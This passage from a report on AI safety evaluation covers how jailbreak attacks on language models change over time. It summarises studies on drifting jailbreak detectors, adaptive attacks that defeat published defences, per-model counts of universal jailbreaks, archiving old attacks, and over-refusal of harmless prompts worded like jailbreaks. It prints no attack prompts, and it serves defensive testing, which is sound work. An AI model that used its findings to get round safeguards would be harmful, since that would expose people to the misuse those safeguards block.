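Such tests can show what goes wrong and how often it does so per task, but the overall failure rate also depends on how much people will use the ability. If a model misbehaves in 2% of overnight coding tasks, and these could make up 0.1% to 5% of all conversations, the overall rate could be anywhere from 2 to 100 per 100,000 conversations. A forecast should therefore give the rate per task and the assumed level of use separately. Once a limited release has begun, real requests can replace both the invented tasks and the guess about use. At that stage there is no old data to discard, so the window should reach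 back to the first day of the release.

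## Jailbreak attempts that change over time

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model ignore its safety training and answer a request it would normally refuse. When a developer blocks a popular jailbreak, attackers look for another, so jailbreaks change in response to a model's defences. Most other changes in chatbot use, such as the shift from work to personal topics, have little to do with those defences.

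### A detector that aged over nine months

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this change with about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. The jailbreaks are "universal", meaning people can reuse them with almost any harmful request. The researchers trained a small language model to tell jailbreaks from harmless requests, using human labels from the first month only. When set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless requests, this detector missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

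They then retrained the detector every week without new human labels. The current detector labelled each week's prompts, and the researchers added those prompts and labels to the training data for the next detector. Over the whole period, this cut the share of missed jailbreaks from about 4% to 0.3% at the same false-alarm rate. Retraining with human labels for every prompt did no better.

The data may understate how fast attacks change. Chatbot providers don't publish their logs, so Piet and colleagues rebuilt much of the daily mix from votes on a website where people shared jailbreaks. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, on average half in proportion to total net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) and half in proportion to how fast the votes were rising. Votes tend to accumulate, so a jailbreak that was popular in spring could still make up much of the autumn sample after people had stopped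 using it. The roughly 3,000 jailbreaks also come from only 76 distinct texts, each paired with about 40 different harmful requests on average, so a text that a detector has learned to recognize will keep reappearing in the data.

### Why self-labelling fails on new attacks

Self-labelling works as long as each week's jailbreaks resemble earlier ones enough for the detector to recognize most of them. The ones it recognizes include some new variations, and training on these prepares it for the next, slightly different batch. Over many weeks, the detector can keep up even as attacks become very different from the original ones. But if an attack looks like nothing in the training data, the detector labels it harmless, and the next detector trains on that wrong label.

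The method gets worse when the detector starts with less data or is retrained less often. In one experiment, the researchers used human labels from only the first week and allowed 0.3% false alarms. The detector missed 2.7% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining and 4.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. When humans supplied the labels for retraining, it never missed more than 0.4%, however long the interval.

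The researchers tested the self-labelling detector on two kinds of machine-generated jailbreak that were absent from the data. It caught only 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other.

Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for such cases. When a prompt has produced a harmful response, the monitor separates the harmful request from the text around it. It then combines that text with ten other harmful requests, tries them on a small test model, and raises an alarm if the responses contain at least five kinds of harm. A jailbreak can trigger this alarm without resembling any earlier one. The monitor caught 51% of the successful attacks of one new kind and 79% of those of the other.

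The monitor was less accurate than the detector on the 2023 jailbreaks. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the monitor missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and 18.5% of all jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2% of all jailbreaks. The monitor examines only prompts that have already produced a harmful response, so it misses unsuccessful attempts and cannot block an attack in advance. Its best use is to alert human analysts, who can add new jailbreaks to the detector's training data.

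Later systems automate some of this work. The guardrail in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) updates itself when an input looks unlike anything in its training data. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) instead proposes monitoring the whole stream of attacks for signs that it no longer matches known sources.

Piet and colleagues kept all the old data each time they retrained their detector. A prompt that was a jailbreak in March is still a jailbreak in December, so the old labels remain correct and there is no concept drift in the narrow sense. The detector needs new examples as jailbreaks change, but the old ones can stay in the training data.

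### When attackers adapt to the defence

Piet and colleagues assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't try to get around it. Their data also come from 2023, so we can infer little about current defences from their error rates.

Defences do much worse when attackers adapt to them. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences, most of which had allowed almost no successful attacks in their original evaluations. Attacks tailored to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time.

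By late 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, but some systems took far more work to break than others. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares the safeguards against biological misuse in two models released six months apart. An expert broke one model's safeguards in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the other's required a new attack and took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, because its defences were better.

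In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI tested four leading models against combinations of mostly public jailbreak methods. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and an expert chose another 500. They counted a combination as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one of five areas, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

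| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

Against Grok 4.5, 6% of the random combinations were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. The expert used the same methods but knew which ones tended to work, so an average over all known attacks can badly understate what a skilled attacker can do. None of these attacks changed in response to the model's answers. The two models that scored zero resisted a large set of fixed attacks, but they might not resist an attacker who adapts.

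### Measuring frequency and measuring resistance

A developer may want to know how often attacks will succeed in ordinary traffic, or whether the model can withstand someone determined to break it. Suppose that attack i makes up a share wᵢ of current prompts and works against the candidate model a share sᵢ of the time. The overall rate of successful attacks is

w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + …,

while the worst case among known attacks is simply the largest sᵢ. The shares wᵢ change as attacks spread and go out of fashion, so estimating them requires recent data. The developer measures sᵢ by running the attack on the candidate model today, so the attack's age adds no drift error.

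Suppose attack A makes up 200 of every 100,000 prompts this month and works 1% of the time. Attack B was popular last year and nobody sends it now, but it would work 80% of the time. The current rate of successful attacks is 2 per 100,000 prompts. If people rediscovered B and sent it half as often as A, the rate would rise to 82 per 100,000.

No single window measures both the current rate and the worst case. A recent window gives the right current rate but leaves out B, so its worst-case estimate is 1%. A window long enough to include B would reveal the weakness but overstate how often people send B today.

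B may even be missing from recent logs because the current model resists it. Attackers have little reason to keep sending a prompt that fails, so the logs mostly contain prompts that seemed worth trying against the current model. A candidate model may have different weaknesses. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the ten universal jailbreaks that the expert's combinations had produced for biology no longer worked. In each of the other four areas, they found about as many universal jailbreaks as before, or more. A developer can't assume that a new model keeps all the defences of the current one, and replaying only recent conversations could miss a weakness that has returned.

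### Counting attempts in recent traffic

Attempts are easier to count than successes because they are more common. While cleaning a set of harmless requests from WildChat, Piet and colleagues found 54 hidden jailbreaks among about 19,700 prompts, or roughly 270 per 100,000. This is a minimum, because they checked only prompts that had drawn a toxic response from a test model. At that rate, a developer who examines 10,000 prompts a day would see about 190 attempts a week. If these were independent, the estimate would have a relative standard error of about 7%, and the developer would have little need to look further back. The real error is larger because people copy popular jailbreaks, so attempts are not independent, as with other failures.

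A detector can also show a rise in attacks when there was none. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) points out that a threshold chosen using one set of harmless prompts may give a different false-alarm rate when harmless traffic changes. Suppose a detector catches nearly all of those 270 attempts and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, raising about 370 alarms per 100,000 prompts. If users start writing more crime fiction and the false-alarm rate doubles, the total rises to about 470, and attacks seem to have increased by about a quarter. The developer can check for this by having people label a small, recent sample of flagged prompts.

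### Testing against an archive

To measure worst-case performance, the developer should keep an archive of old attacks and run it on every candidate model. Adding an attack can raise the largest success rate but never lower it, and dropping one may hide a weakness.

The archive should also include some attacks that failed, because an attack that was too complicated for last year's model may work on a more capable one. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 published attack methods on 12 models and found that smaller models were sometimes harder to jailbreak because they couldn't follow complicated instructions.

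The success rate of the best attack method describes the risk from a determined person better than the average across methods, because an attacker free to choose would use the best one. In *SoK*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried 13 attack methods on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Against OpenAI's o1-mini, the methods worked 17% of the time on average, and the most successful one worked 69% of the time. Against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the average was 23% and the highest rate was 80%.

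The highest of many measured success rates is usually too high because it partly reflects luck. Suppose 1,000 attacks each work 5% of the time, and the developer tries each on 20 harmful requests. The best one will probably work on at least five of the 20, a measured success rate of at least 25%. Retesting the most successful attacks on new requests corrects for this. Timm and colleagues first tried each combination on eight requests per area, then tried the promising ones on 24 different requests, and used the full set of 72 only for combinations that passed both rounds.

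### Do old attacks go stale?

One objection to keeping an archive is that old attacks stop working. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn about it. *JailMeter* found that published attacks generally succeed less often against newer models. In Xu and colleagues' tests, one method from 2024 worked 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 but never against three of the later models.

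But the same method still worked 95% of the time against Qwen3-235B and 99% of the time against DeepSeek-V3, two other later models. The method that worked 80% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from 2023, more than a year before that model's release. An attack that no longer works against one developer's models may still work well against another's, and evaluators can only find out by running it.

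Attacks that no longer work take time to run and grade. They do no other harm if the developer reports the worst results, but they distort an average. If ten of 100 archived attacks work 80% of the time and the others never work, the average success rate is 8%. Adding 100 more that never work cuts it to 4%, though an attacker still has the same ten working attacks. A developer with a limited grading budget could try the attacks that seem to have stopped working on a few requests each, then run the full test on any that show some success.

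The more serious objection is that developers can train on the archive. A model may then refuse the exact prompts it was trained on but still comply with slightly different ones. Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public jailbreaks to work less well for this reason, but say that the underlying methods carry over to new wordings. An archive should therefore store methods as well as prompts, so that evaluators can write new prompts for each test. The software in *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) turned 30 published attacks into runnable tests in an average of about 28 minutes each, so keeping such an archive up to date need not take much work.

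Training may also teach a model to refuse any prompt that looks like a jailbreak, even if the request is harmless. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with the same harmful requests in plain form and as jailbreaks. The average share of unsafe responses rose from 11% for the plain requests to 19% for the jailbreaks, but for three models it fell. The paper lists this kind of refusal as one possible explanation for the drop, along with real robustness, grading errors and failure to understand the altered prompts. A developer could check by putting harmless requests in the same jailbreak wording. A model that refuses those too has learned to recognize the wording, and may miss jailbreaks that are worded differently.

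Xu and colleagues looked for signs that newer models had been trained on the benchmark's harmful requests, and concluded that this could not explain all the improvement. It is still sensible to keep part of the archive secret. Maple and colleagues do not publish their attacks, partly to stop developers from tuning models to them, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) says that FAR.AI withheld some of its attacks.

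Both objections weaken the evidence from a pass much more than the evidence from a failure. If an old attack works, the model has a weakness that anyone with a copy of the attack can use. A model that resists every old attack may still fail against a new one, as most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested did. The developer should keep the archive but also needs people or programs that look for new attacks on each candidate model. The developer can add any they find to the archive, as Timm and colleagues recommend.

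### What malware researchers learned about time

Researchers who build malware detectors face the same problem of changing attacks, and have studied it for longer. Some published detectors for malicious Android apps had near-perfect F1 scores of up to 0.99. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) argued that many such scores were inflated because the detectors were trained on newer apps than some of those they were tested on. A detector trained on apps from 2016 and tested on apps from 2015, for example, has learned from apps that didn't exist yet in 2015. Malware comes in families, so one later example can help the detector recognize many earlier relatives.

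Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the work in an extended version of *TESSERACT* with 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018, training detectors on the first year and testing them on the next four. Performance fell by up to 50% once they corrected for dates and unrealistic proportions of malware.

The share of a jailbreak detector's alarms that are false also depends on how common jailbreaks are. In Piet and colleagues' dataset, jailbreaks make up about one in six prompts. If the retrained detector wrongly flags 1% of the other prompts, only about 5% of its alarms on that dataset would be false. At the rate they found in WildChat, 270 jailbreaks per 100,000, nearly 80% would be false, even though the detector is equally accurate in both cases.

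When testing a chatbot against an archive of jailbreak attempts, the developer can also report results separately for attacks that became public before the model's training ended and those that appeared later. If the model resists only the older attacks, it may have learned those particular attacks rather than a general defence. But the newer attacks may also be stronger, so a gap is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the model lacks a general defence.

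Some malware researchers already test on old and new attacks together. *Retrofit* (2025) trains a detector on data from one period after another, and each time tests it on the current test set and all the earlier ones. This shows whether training on new malware has made the detector worse at catching old malware. A chatbot developer can do the same after every safety update, with a separate score for each year's jailbreaks.
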